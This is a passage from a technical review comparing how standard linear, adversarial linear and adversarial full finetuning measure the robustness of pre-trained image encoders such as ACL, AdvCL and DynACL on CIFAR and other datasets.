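The benefit of ALF also depends on the encoder's size. On the larger ResNet-50, ALF raised RoCL's robust accuracy only from 43.56% to 45.33%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.99% to 80.79%. RoCL therefore lost almost three points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained, compared with less than half a point on ResNet-18.

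ALF doesn't always help. *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a case where the head trained on clean images did better than the one trained on attacked images. The pre-training method in that case already generates attacks with an adversarially trained linear classifier, which may have left little for ALF to improve. Because the protocols nest, the reversal itself must come from imperfect training or from the difference between training loss and test accuracy.

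### When there is nothing for the head to rescue

Addepalli and colleagues tested ALF on an encoder with no robustness. They trained a WideResNet-34-10, a network with about 46 million weights, on clean CIFAR-100 images. It reached 80.86% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. With an adversarially trained linear head, clean accuracy was 80.10% and robust accuracy was still 0.00%. This held under both PGD and GAMA, a stronger attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in much less time.

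Clean accuracy stayed near 80%, probably because the adversarial loss shrank the head's weights. If every useful feature is fragile, this loss mainly pushes all the weights towards zero, which makes wrong predictions less confident. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which class has the highest score. The ALF head in the worked example lost a lot of clean accuracy because it could rely on a steady feature instead.

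*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines the features more directly, by comparing each network's prediction with the class of the nearest training image in feature space. For a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the two agreed on 99.99% of attacked images, and both had 0% accuracy. The attack had moved the features in among the training images of a wrong class, where adjusting a flat boundary is unlikely to help. For an adversarially trained network, the two agreed on only 67.95% of attacked images. Its attacked features more often landed where the position of the boundary can decide the outcome.

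ALF also performed poorly in a more practical setting. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that adversarially training only the linear layer on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, noticeably lowered clean accuracy, while two attacks on pre-trained encoders still succeeded more than half the time on average. Freezing the encoder helps the attacker here, because anyone with a copy of the public encoder already knows most of the finished classifier.

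Addepalli and colleagues found that adversarially training the head could not add robustness to a fragile encoder. They also ran the opposite experiment, starting from a robust encoder and finetuning all of it on clean images. Robust accuracy under GAMA fell from 26.36% to 0.11%, while clean accuracy rose from 60.22% to 76.11%. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) also found that linear probing kept more inherited robustness than the other kinds of clean finetuning it tested.

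### What the gap between SLF and ALF means

Since both protocols use the same encoder, it is tempting to treat the difference between their robust accuracies as a diagnostic. Fan and colleagues did this in 2021 with four encoders on CIFAR-10, using PGD:

| Pre-training | SLF robust | ALF robust | Gap | SLF clean | ALF clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.40% | 46.75% | 2.35 | 79.77% | 79.06% |
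| RoCL | 39.54% | 43.11% | 3.57 | 79.90% | 77.33% |
| ACL | 42.87% | 45.40% | 2.53 | 77.88% | 77.71% |
| AdvCL | 50.45% | 52.01% | 1.56 | 80.85% | 79.39% |

They noted that the gap was much smaller for their own method, AdvCL, than for the others, and that AdvCL with SLF beat every other encoder with ALF. They concluded that AdvCL's features give satisfactory robustness without adversarial finetuning.

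AdvCL's robust accuracy is strong evidence for its encoder. It reached 50.45% with a head trained on clean images, while the best competitor reached only 46.75% with a head trained on attacked images. The gap between the two protocols adds much less evidence. AdvCL's gap is less than half of RoCL's, but only 0.79 points smaller than the supervised encoder's.

The gap also depends heavily on who trains the heads. For RoCL, on the same dataset and the same type of network, Kim and colleagues measured a gap of 7.42 points and Fan and colleagues measured 3.57 points. Their SLF scores differ by less than a point, so nearly all the disagreement comes from ALF, which the two groups ran with different learning rates and numbers of epochs. That disagreement over one method is larger than the differences between the four methods in the table.

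More fundamentally, a small gap doesn't imply a robust encoder. The standard encoder of Addepalli and colleagues has no robustness, yet its gap is exactly zero, the smallest possible if ALF is working properly.

The worked example helps explain what the gap measures. If the attacker instead shifts each feature by 10% of its class average (0.1 for the feature that averages 1 and 0.2 for the one that averages 2), both features lose the same proportion of their value, so the best weights are still in the ratio 1 to 2. SLF and ALF then find equally good heads, with 97.8% robust accuracy. If the shifts are 90% of the class averages, the two heads are again equally good, but robust accuracy is 58.8%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

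So a gap appears when some useful features are more fragile than others and ALF can shift weight between them. The gap measures how unevenly the fragility is spread, not the total amount. A large gap means the encoder contains steadier features that a head trained on clean data underuses. When the gap is small, only the level of robust accuracy distinguishes a well-defended encoder from a very fragile one.

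Even the level needs care. The gains from ALF shrink under AutoAttack, and for ACL the normalisation settings can matter far more than the choice of head. Addepalli and colleagues prefer frozen-encoder tests to AFF because AFF changes the encoder a great deal and its results depend on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight on robustness. This is a good reason to prefer them for comparing representations, but the two sets of RoCL results show that training only a linear layer doesn't remove the dependence on training settings. Addepalli and colleagues themselves chose the learning rate for their linear heads from values between 0.05 and 5, and used 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop training.

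### Can a head trained on clean images be enough?

Fan and colleagues wanted an encoder that needs no attacks after pre-training. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) shows theoretically that this kind of goal is achievable in a simplified setting. It covers a transformer that learns in context, meaning that it receives a few labelled examples of a new task as input and classifies new cases without changing its weights. After adversarial pre-training on many tasks with Gaussian classes, clean examples are enough to make the transformer an optimal robust classifier for a new task, in the limit. With standard pre-training, it doesn't become one even with unlimited data.

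The theorem supports the goal more than it supports SLF. In the transformer, adversarial pre-training shaped the rule that turns clean examples into a classifier, so the rule can give less weight to fragile features. SLF instead uses ordinary logistic regression, which favours the features that are most predictive on clean images, so all the protection has to come from the encoder's features.

Those features may also be robust only on familiar kinds of images. Nern and colleagues put SLF heads on an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and tested it on three other datasets. To measure how fragile the features were, they searched for the attack that moves each image's features furthest and averaged the distances. They call this average the adversarial sensitivity score, and it was 1.27 on ImageNet.

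| Dataset | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

The encoder's weights were the same in every row. Nern and colleagues think the likely cause is that CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are tiny and had to be enlarged to ImageNet's resolution, which makes them look quite unlike the pre-training images. Clean accuracy did not reflect the problem, as it was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 than on Intel Image.

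The score requires no labels or head, so anyone can compute it before choosing a protocol. A score far above the one on the pre-training data is a sign that robustness will not carry over through SLF. Scores are comparable only for the same encoder, though, because they depend on the scale of the features.

With this encoder, full finetuning on clean images led to higher robust accuracy than SLF on all three datasets. Nern and colleagues measured 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST, both far above the SLF results, and 85.8% on Intel Image, only half a point above SLF. These results are exceptions to the usual finding that full finetuning on clean images destroys robustness. With the encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-100, whose images have the same format as CIFAR-10's, the usual pattern returned on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 3.9% with full finetuning and 42.2% with SLF.

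### What a linear head misses

A linear head can use only those class differences that a flat boundary can separate. An encoder may hold more information than that, arranged in a more complicated way. Addepalli and colleagues checked this by putting three kinds of classifier on frozen encoders from DeACL and their own method, ProFeAT: a linear head, a two-layer head, and a vote among the ten nearest training images in feature space. They trained both kinds of head on clean images and measured robust accuracy under GAMA. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

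| Classifier | DeACL, CIFAR-10 | ProFeAT, CIFAR-10 | DeACL, CIFAR-100 | ProFeAT, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 83.60% / 49.62% | 87.44% / 52.24% | 52.90% / 24.66% | 61.05% / 27.41% |
| Two-layer head | 85.66% / 48.74% | 89.37% / 50.00% | 55.05% / 22.04% | 63.81% / 26.10% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.00% / 54.58% | 87.38% / 55.77% | 56.82% / 31.26% | 58.09% / 32.26% |

In all four columns, adding a second layer to the head raised clean accuracy by about two to three points and lowered robust accuracy by about one to three. This fits the earlier explanation that a more flexible head trained on clean images can use more of the predictive information in the features, including the fragile part. The results don't show that flexible heads are bad for robustness, because Addepalli and colleagues didn't train the two-layer head on attacked images. Chen and colleagues froze the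 early part of a network, and their experiments suggest that adversarially training several later layers can recover a lot of robustness.

ProFeAT's lead over DeACL in clean accuracy shrinks from 3.84 to 0.38 points on CIFAR-10, and from 8.15 to 1.27 points on CIFAR-100, when nearest neighbours replace the linear head. DeACL's features evidently hold more class information than a linear head can extract, so much of ProFeAT's lead under SLF comes from arranging information to suit a linear head. That lead matters to someone who plans to use a linear head, but it is weaker evidence that ProFeAT's features hold more class information.

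The high robust accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifiers is misleading, as Addepalli and colleagues warn. They generated the attacked images by running GAMA against a linear head, then gave those images to the nearest-neighbour classifier. An attack designed for one classifier is usually weaker against another, so 54.58% is an upper bound on DeACL's nearest-neighbour robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fair test would attack the nearest-neighbour vote directly, searching for changes that bring an image's features closer to those of training images from the wrong class.

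## What does adversarial full finetuning measure once the encoder can change?

AFF uses the pre-trained encoder only as a starting point, so its score reflects both pre-training and finetuning. Finetuning adds a lot, because adversarial training can produce a fairly robust classifier even from random weights. An AFF score is therefore weak evidence about pre-training unless it is compared with the score from the same finetuning started from random weights.

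### The random-initialisation baseline

Jiang and colleagues made this comparison in 2020, using a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and PGD attacks. They finetuned encoders from ordinary SimCLR and from three versions of ACL, which differ in the views they attack during pre-training:

| Starting point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90% | 49.36% | |
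| SimCLR, no attacks | 81.57% | 49.97% | 0.61 |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% | 0.76 |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.82% | 52.11% | 2.75 |
| ACL, two clean and two attacked views (final version) | 82.19% | 52.82% | 3.46 |

Pre-training accounts for only 3.46 points of the best score. The version of pre-training that attacks both views led to lower clean accuracy than finetuning from random weights.

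The SimCLR row is useful as a second baseline, because it helps to separate the benefit of any pre-training from the benefit of robust pre-training:

$$52.82 = \underbrace{49.36}_{\text{no pre-training}} + \underbrace{0.61}_{\text{clean pre-training}} + \underbrace{2.85}_{\text{attacks in pre-training}}$$

Chen and colleagues ran the same three conditions for each of their label-free puzzles, and their results split very differently:

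| Pre-training task | No pre-training | Change from clean pre-training | Further change from attacks in pre-training | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked patch | 47.22% | +3.20 | +0.63 | 51.05% |
| Rotation | 47.22% | +3.73 | −0.55 | 50.40% |
| Shuffled tiles | 47.22% | +3.72 | −1.33 | 49.61% |

Nearly all the gain here comes from pre-training on clean images. Adding attacks to the pre-training lowered the final score for two of the three puzzles, although differences of half a point could easily be chance. An encoder can therefore beat random weights by three points under AFF even if the attacks in its pre-training contributed nothing.

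The gain also varies with the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-100, ACL raised robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33%, a gain of 5.26 points. On CIFAR-10 with the much larger WideResNet-34-10, the gain was only 1.26 points, from 55.46% to 56.72%.

The baseline has to use the same recipe as the encoder it is compared with. Chen and colleagues' masked-patch pre-training gained 3.83 points over random weights in their own experiments, but only 0.47 points when Jiang and colleagues tested it with a different network and the TRADES loss. For the same reason, ACL's gain is hard to compare with the older result of Hendrycks and colleagues, who reported that adversarial pre-training improved robust accuracy by about ten points over the previous best method.

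### How much time a pre-trained start saves

Starting from ACL's weights also makes finetuning much faster. Robust accuracy on held-out images reached 47.38% after one epoch, and Jiang and colleagues needed 74 more epochs to reach that level from random weights. The baseline therefore trained for at least three times as long as the pre-trained encoders, which normally got 25 epochs. If both had stopped at 25, the final gap would probably have been wider than 3.46 points.

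The 74 epochs may partly reflect the learning-rate schedule. Robust accuracy often jumps when the learning rate drops, so a run that lowers the rate late also reaches a given accuracy late. Chen and colleagues found a smaller reduction in epochs. Training from random weights produced their best classifier at epoch 99, compared with epochs 45 to 60 after clean pre-training and 46 to 50 after adversarial pre-training. They concluded that robust pre-training mainly speeds up finetuning, but in their results clean pre-training gave most of that speed-up.

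The saving is also small compared with the compute used for pre-training, which took 1,000 epochs for ACL. Measured in forward passes as before, an epoch of ACL takes about 32 units per image (two clean views at 3 units each, and two views under 5-step attacks at 13 each). An epoch of AFF with TRADES takes about 26. Saving 74 epochs of AFF offsets about 6% of the pre-training compute, so roughly 17 tasks would have to share the encoder before the total saving matched the compute used to pre-train it.

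### When labels are scarce

These results all use every CIFAR-10 label. Pre-training can matter far more when labels are scarce, but the experiment behind this claim used a separate semi-supervised routine rather than standard AFF. Jiang and colleagues first pre-trained on all the images without labels. Starting from those weights, they trained on the few labelled images without attacks and used the resulting classifier to guess labels for the other images. They then went back to the pre-trained weights and ran adversarial training on all the images, using the guesses where real labels were missing. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

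| Starting point | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 70.79% / 50.43% | 41.88% / 30.46% |
| Masked patch | 72.16% / 50.37% | 53.54% / 37.75% |
| ACL | 76.66% / 51.09% | 75.66% / 50.67% |

With 1% of the labels, or about 500 images, ACL pre-training raised robust accuracy by 20 points. With 10%, the gain was only 0.66 points, less than with all the labels, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily as labels become scarcer.

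The quality of the guessed labels probably explains most of the jump. With 1% of the real labels, 86.73% of the guesses were right when training started from ACL, compared with 37.67% without pre-training. Good guesses require features that separate the classes on clean images, but those features need not be robust. Starting from an ordinary SimCLR encoder might have led to equally accurate guesses, but Jiang and colleagues did not include one in this comparison. The 20-point gain is therefore strong evidence that pre-training helps, but much weaker evidence that making the pre-training robust contributed to the gain.

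### The dispute over AFF

Addepalli and colleagues left AFF out of their primary evaluation of ProFeAT because they thought its dependence on the finetuning settings could make the results misleading.

Good evidence supports this objection. The two published AFF scores for RoCL differ by more than ten points, which is about three times ACL's gain over random weights. Differences between recipes can therefore easily be larger than the effect AFF is supposed to detect.

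The benchmark in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* shows how much the number of epochs can matter. It includes two versions of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a mid-sized convolutional network. Both were pre-trained on ImageNet with labels, one with attacks and one without. The scores below are from full finetuning with plain adversarial training, averaged over six small datasets and five kinds of test image: clean, corrupted (by noise or blur, for example), and attacked in three ways.

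| Pre-training | After 5 epochs | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| With attacks | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| Without attacks | 3.2% | 47.3% |

The encoder pre-trained with attacks was far ahead after 5 epochs but 12 points behind after 50. The order also reversed with the TRADES loss, but by much smaller margins. Across all 80 combinations of encoder and loss, robustly pre-trained encoders took the top four places after 5 epochs, but the best of them came ninth after 50. Some of the encoders that overtook them were pre-trained on much larger datasets, so the overall ranking is less controlled than the comparison between the two ConvNeXt encoders.

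The main argument for AFF is that someone who wants the most robust classifier and has enough compute will usually finetune the whole model, and AFF measures the result. In the same benchmark, the top-ranked combination averaged 66% after 50 epochs of full finetuning, while the top-ranked combination with an adversarially trained linear head averaged 30%.

Addepalli and colleagues partly accept this. They acknowledge the "practical relevance" of AFF and report AFF results when they transfer ProFeAT to other datasets. They cite AFF's improvement over linear heads after only 25 epochs as a practical benefit.

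Their objection is convincing against using a single AFF score to rank representations. It is weaker against an AFF experiment that includes a randomly initialized encoder and a clean-pre-trained one, and reports results at several training lengths. The reversal in the ConvNeXt results is useful to someone choosing an encoder, because it shows that robust pre-training helps most when there is little time to finetune.

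### Does finetuning erase the starting point?

If AFF changes the encoder enough, the starting point might stop mattering, and some results suggest this. With a frozen encoder and an adversarially trained head, switching between ACL's two sets of normalisation settings changed robust accuracy by 44 points. Under AFF, Jiang and colleagues got 52.36% with the settings for clean images and 52.82% with those for attacked images, a gap of only 0.46 points.

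Chen and colleagues' three puzzles show a milder version of this. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.59% to 45.10% when they froze the pre-trained blocks and adversarially trained the rest, but only from 49.61% to 51.05% when they adversarially trained everything. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one and reports a related pattern. The self-supervised encoders were generally more robust with linear heads, but their advantage narrowed considerably after finetuning.

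But finetuning doesn't always make up for poor pre-training. Jiang and colleagues also pre-trained ACL with one set of normalisation settings for both clean and attacked images. After AFF, robust accuracy was only 40.10%, more than nine points below the result from random weights. The version that attacks one view reached 35.60%. AFF can therefore show when a pre-trained encoder is a worse starting point than random weights.

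### When a non-robust start holds finetuning back

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found more extreme failures in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They finetuned all the weights of six widely used encoders, pre-trained without attacks, on five datasets of birds, dog breeds, car models, aircraft variants and the general objects of Caltech256. They trained for 50 epochs on attacked images, using an attack similar to PGD that sets its own step size.

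Ngnawé and colleagues varied the attack budget from 1/255 to 9/255 with two of the encoders and compared clean accuracy with that of ordinary finetuning. Even a budget of 1/255 could lower clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10 points in every case. Some classifiers ended below 5% clean accuracy. They call this suboptimal transfer.

Training curves suggest a cause. In ordinary finetuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on cars and past epoch 30 on aircraft. The correlation between longer delays and worse final accuracy was above 90%. Ngnawé and colleagues think that full-strength attacks distort the features the new task needs before the classifier has learned to use them, which leaves too little time to learn the task. The correlation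 fits this explanation, but another factor, such as task difficulty, could cause both the delay and the low accuracy.

Their remedy is to start with clean images and raise the budget gradually. If ε<sub>g</sub> is the target budget, the budget at epoch *t* is

$$
\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\varepsilon_g & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge 37\end{cases}
$$

They chose epoch 12 because the model had nearly finished learning the aircraft task by then under ordinary finetuning, and epoch 37 because the average delay was about 37 epochs.

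The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of encoder and dataset, at both 4/255 and 8/255. Robust accuracy rose in 21 combinations at 4/255 and in 28 at 8/255. The gradual increase seems essential. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained one encoder on the car dataset and jumped from no attack to 4/255 at epoch 12, clean accuracy was 1.90%, against 84.70% with the normal schedule. Raising the budget steadily from the first epoch to the last worked almost as well as the normal schedule.

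They also tested encoders pre-trained with attacks, which makes it possible to see how much of the problem comes from the starting point. These are the results for the larger ConvNeXt-Base at 4/255, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Pre-training | Attack budget in finetuning | Aircraft | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | Fixed | 7.60% / 4.50% | 83.27% / 61.54% |
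| Without attacks | Rising | 78.40% / 38.00% | 89.41% / 61.45% |
| With attacks | Fixed | 78.30% / 62.00% | 85.20% / 67.11% |
| With attacks | Rising | 80.20% / 49.70% | 87.92% / 66.89% |

With a fixed budget, robust pre-training raised robust accuracy by 57.5 points on aircraft but only 5.6 on Caltech256. On aircraft, the schedule improves the non-robust start by 33.5 points, so much of the failure comes from the difficulty of training from that start. Even with the schedule, the non-robust start remains 24 points behind the robust one with a fixed budget, although their clean accuracy is almost equal. The robust encoder was pre-trained on fewer images, so extra data can't explain its lead.

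These results are clear evidence that 50 epochs of AFF don't necessarily erase the effect of the starting point. The schedule helps the non-robust encoder but lowers the robust encoder's robust accuracy on aircraft by more than 12 points, so using the same AFF recipe for both encoders doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also proposed a metric that covers the whole range of attack sizes. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

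$$
\text{expected robustness}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon
$$

They estimate it by attacking the classifier in steps of 1/255. For a target of 4/255, the estimate is (½*A*<sub>0</sub> + *A*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub> + *A*<sub>3</sub> + ½*A*<sub>4</sub>)/4, where *A*<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy at *i*/255.

For the ConvNeXt without robust pre-training, the two schedules gave almost the same robust accuracy on Caltech256 (61.54% and 61.45%), but expected robustness was 73.08% with the fixed budget and 77.23% with the rising one. The classifier trained with the rising schedule was more accurate on clean images and under weaker attacks, which the usual robust accuracy doesn't measure. The rising schedule gave higher expected robustness in all 30 combinations at both budgets.

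Expected robustness treats every attack size as equally likely, though, and an attacker who can use the full budget has little reason to use less. It can therefore be higher for a classifier that is easier to attack at full budget. For a Swin transformer pre-trained with attacks and finetuned on cars, the rising schedule increased expected robustness from 72.42% to 73.15% but lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 60.10% to 54.20%. In this case, the fixed budget is still the better choice against a determined attacker.

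### Why SimCLR did not fail in the same way

Jiang and colleagues' SimCLR result seems hard to reconcile with these failures. A SimCLR encoder has almost no robustness with a linear head trained on clean images, but under AFF it reached 81.57% clean and 49.97% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than when starting from random weights. Chen and colleagues' clean-pre-trained encoders also did well on CIFAR-10.

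The difference in datasets is the best-supported explanation, because Ngnawé and colleagues saw the same encoder fail on aircraft and do well on Caltech256. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten distinct classes, and SimCLR was pre-trained on those same images. The aircraft dataset has only 3,334 training images in 100 similar-looking classes, and the encoders were pre-trained on other images. Telling similar aircraft apart probably depends on small details that an attack can easily hide.

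Training length may matter just as much. Jiang and colleagues trained for only 25 epochs, but on CIFAR-10 that is about 1.25 million images, whereas 50 epochs on aircraft is about 167,000. A delay of 30 epochs on aircraft covers about 100,000 images, or two epochs of CIFAR-10, so the SimCLR encoder may have gone through a similar delay and still had most of its training left.

The models and image sizes also differ. Jiang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on tiny images, while Ngnawé and colleagues used larger networks, including transformers, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. A ResNet-50 also failed on aircraft, with 8.40% clean accuracy at 4/255, so the use of transformers can't fully explain the failures.

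The loss and the optimiser may also have helped SimCLR. Jiang and colleagues used TRADES, which lets the classifier learn the task from clean images while it learns to resist attacks, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues trained only on attacked images when the budget was fixed. Jiang and colleagues also used plain gradient descent with momentum and a high learning rate of 0.1, which may have quickly moved the network away from SimCLR's fragile features. That would also help explain why SimCLR's final robust accuracy was only 0.61 points above that of random weights.

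## How do the protocols trade clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy?

In 2023, Luo and colleagues put seven pre-trained ResNet-18 encoders through all three protocols on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

| Pre-training | SLF | ALF | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35% / 46.23% | 83.22% / 47.00% | 80.23% / 48.96% |
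| RoCL | 77.90% / 26.12% | 75.62% / 29.69% | 78.51% / 45.02% |
| ACL | 79.32% / 37.62% | 76.57% / 40.91% | 82.11% / 49.46% |
| AdvCL | 73.23% / 37.46% | 73.15% / 37.28% | 82.31% / 48.58% |
| AdvCL with ImageNet | 80.85% / 42.57% | 79.41% / 42.54% | 83.27% / 49.97% |
| DynACL | 77.41% / 45.04% | 72.87% / 45.72% | 81.84% / 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% / 46.46% | 78.84% / 47.95% | 81.94% / 50.31% |

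AdvCL appears twice. The original version gets its pseudo-labels from a model trained on ImageNet. Luo and colleagues also ran a version that gets them from a model trained only on CIFAR-10, so that it had no more data than the other methods.

Subtracting the SLF scores gives the change, in points, from switching protocol:

| Pre-training | ALF: clean | ALF: robust | AFF: clean | AFF: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
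| Supervised | −1.13 | +0.77 | −4.12 | +2.73 |
| RoCL | −2.28 | +3.57 | +0.61 | +18.90 |
| ACL | −2.75 | +3.29 | +2.79 | +11.84 |
| AdvCL | −0.08 | −0.18 | +9.08 | +11.12 |
| AdvCL with ImageNet | −1.44 | −0.03 | +2.42 | +7.40 |
| DynACL | −4.54 | +0.68 | +4.43 | +5.50 |
| DynACL++ | −0.97 | +1.49 | +2.13 | +3.85 |

### What an adversarially trained head costs

Under ALF, clean accuracy fell for all seven encoders, while robust accuracy rose for five. The earlier worked example showed the same pattern, in which the ALF head stopped using a predictive but fragile feature. The trade-off varied widely between encoders. RoCL lost about 0.6 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained, while DynACL lost almost 7.

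DynACL++ achieved a much better trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy under adversarial linear finetuning (ALF). A likely reason is that its pseudo-label stage already trains the encoder and a linear head together on adversarial examples, so the features suit a robust linear head before ALF begins.

Neither version of AdvCL benefited from ALF. With the CIFAR-10 version, both scores barely changed, so the two heads probably make nearly the same decisions. This would happen if the model's useful features were all about equally fragile. With the ImageNet version, ALF lowered clean accuracy by 1.44 points.

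The smallest changes may be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated adversarial training of a ResNet-18, robust accuracy usually varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs.

### Why AFF can improve both scores

Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) improved both clean and robust accuracy for every self-supervised encoder, but it raised the supervised encoder's robust accuracy and lowered its clean accuracy. This is probably because AFF trains the self-supervised encoders on real labels for the first time, so their features can become both more robust and better at separating the classes. The supervised encoder had already learned from the same labels on the same images, so it had less to gain.

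The pseudo-label methods give this interpretation some support. DynACL++, which has already trained on approximate classes, gained less from AFF than DynACL did on both measures. But it also started from higher scores, so it had less room to improve.

A change of loss could also explain the supervised result. Luo and colleagues trained that encoder with plain adversarial training but used TRADES for AFF. Its clean accuracy after AFF was 80.23%, close to the 79.90% that Jiang and colleagues got with TRADES from random weights. AFF may have moved the encoder towards the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy that TRADES normally produces.

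TRADES doesn't always lower clean accuracy. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially finetuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with each loss. Plain adversarial training gave 85.04% clean and 41.16% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 86.24% and 41.38%. That network was pre-trained without attacks, so it may not behave like Luo and colleagues' supervised encoder. Finetuning their encoder again with plain adversarial training would show whether its lower clean accuracy comes from TRADES or from the encoder.

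### The TRADES weight moves the result along a curve

In the TRADES loss, β multiplies the KL term. Suppose training has reached the minimum, and consider the best pairs of values that the network can achieve for the cross-entropy and KL terms. Along that curve,

$$dL_{\text{CE}} = -\beta\; d\,\mathrm{KL}$$

At the minimum of the total loss, a small reduction in the KL term raises the clean cross-entropy by β times as much. If the increase were smaller, the change would lower the total. Raising β therefore allows a larger increase in clean loss for the same gain in stability.

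Zhang and colleagues showed the effect on accuracy by training a ResNet-18 from random weights on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. These are six of them, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The last column divides the clean accuracy lost since the previous row by the robust accuracy gained:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
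| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 3.03 |

The first gains in robust accuracy reduce clean accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduce it steadily more. The size of the loss also depends on the task. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 added 4.56 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

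An AFF result is one point on a curve like this. Going from β = 2 to β = 5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.50 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.42, a change nearly as large as the supervised encoder's from SLF to AFF. A single pair of accuracies therefore also reflects a choice about how to weigh robustness against clean accuracy.

Most researchers use β = 6 instead of choosing their own value. It is the larger of the two values that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses it for CIFAR-10. Using the same β makes comparisons fairer, but it shows only one balance between clean and adversarial accuracy for each encoder. An encoder that does better than another at β = 6 could do worse at β = 2.

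Changing the loss can have a larger effect than changing the weight. Wang and colleagues also finetuned their transformer with MART, a loss that gives extra weight to misclassified images. Starting from the same pre-trained weights, MART gave 3.35 points more robust accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES, but 10.33 points less clean accuracy.

When clean and robust accuracy both rise, the cause is usually a better trade-off curve between them. With β at 6, Jiang and colleagues got higher clean and robust accuracy starting from ACL's weights than from random ones. Interpolating between Zhang and colleagues' results for β = 4 and β = 5 gives a robust accuracy of roughly 50.5% at ACL's clean accuracy of 82.19%. ACL's robust accuracy is 52.82%, about 2.3 points higher. Jiang and colleagues tested with a somewhat stronger attack, so the real advantage is probably larger.

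### Comparing two pairs when neither wins on both

A classifier is preferable to another under any sensible weighting of clean and adversarial accuracy if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The Pareto frontier consists of the classifiers that no other classifier beats in this way. Among the AFF results, these are DynACL, DynACL++ and AdvCL with ImageNet. Among the SLF results, they are DynACL++ and the supervised encoder.

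Under SLF, DynACL++ has 0.23 points higher robust accuracy than its supervised counterpart, but 4.54 points lower clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues present it as the first self-supervised method to outperform its supervised counterpart, which is true only if clean accuracy is given almost no weight.

One way to choose is to ask how often attacks happen. If a share *q* of the images are attacked and every mistake is equally costly, overall accuracy is

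$$(1-q)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + q\cdot\text{robust accuracy}$$

If a classifier's robust accuracy is *r* points higher than another's and its clean accuracy is *c* points lower, it has higher overall accuracy when the share *q* of images that attackers alter exceeds *c*/(*c* + *r*). Under SLF, DynACL++ beats the supervised encoder only if attackers alter more than 95% of the images. By the same calculation, ALF beats SLF when attackers alter more than 39% of the images for RoCL, 46% for ACL and 87% for DynACL. These thresholds are lower if a mistake on an altered image does more harm than one on a clean image.

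Some papers combine the two numbers into a single score. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports the ordinary average and a score called NRR, whose values match the harmonic mean:

$$\text{NRR} = \frac{2\cdot\text{clean}\cdot\text{robust}}{\text{clean}+\text{robust}}$$

In one comparison, training against a stronger attacker raised robust accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%. The average of the two accuracies fell from 66.41 to 64.24, and their harmonic mean (NRR) fell from 62.70 to 61.47. The supervised encoder also scores higher than DynACL++ on both measures under standard linear finetuning (SLF).

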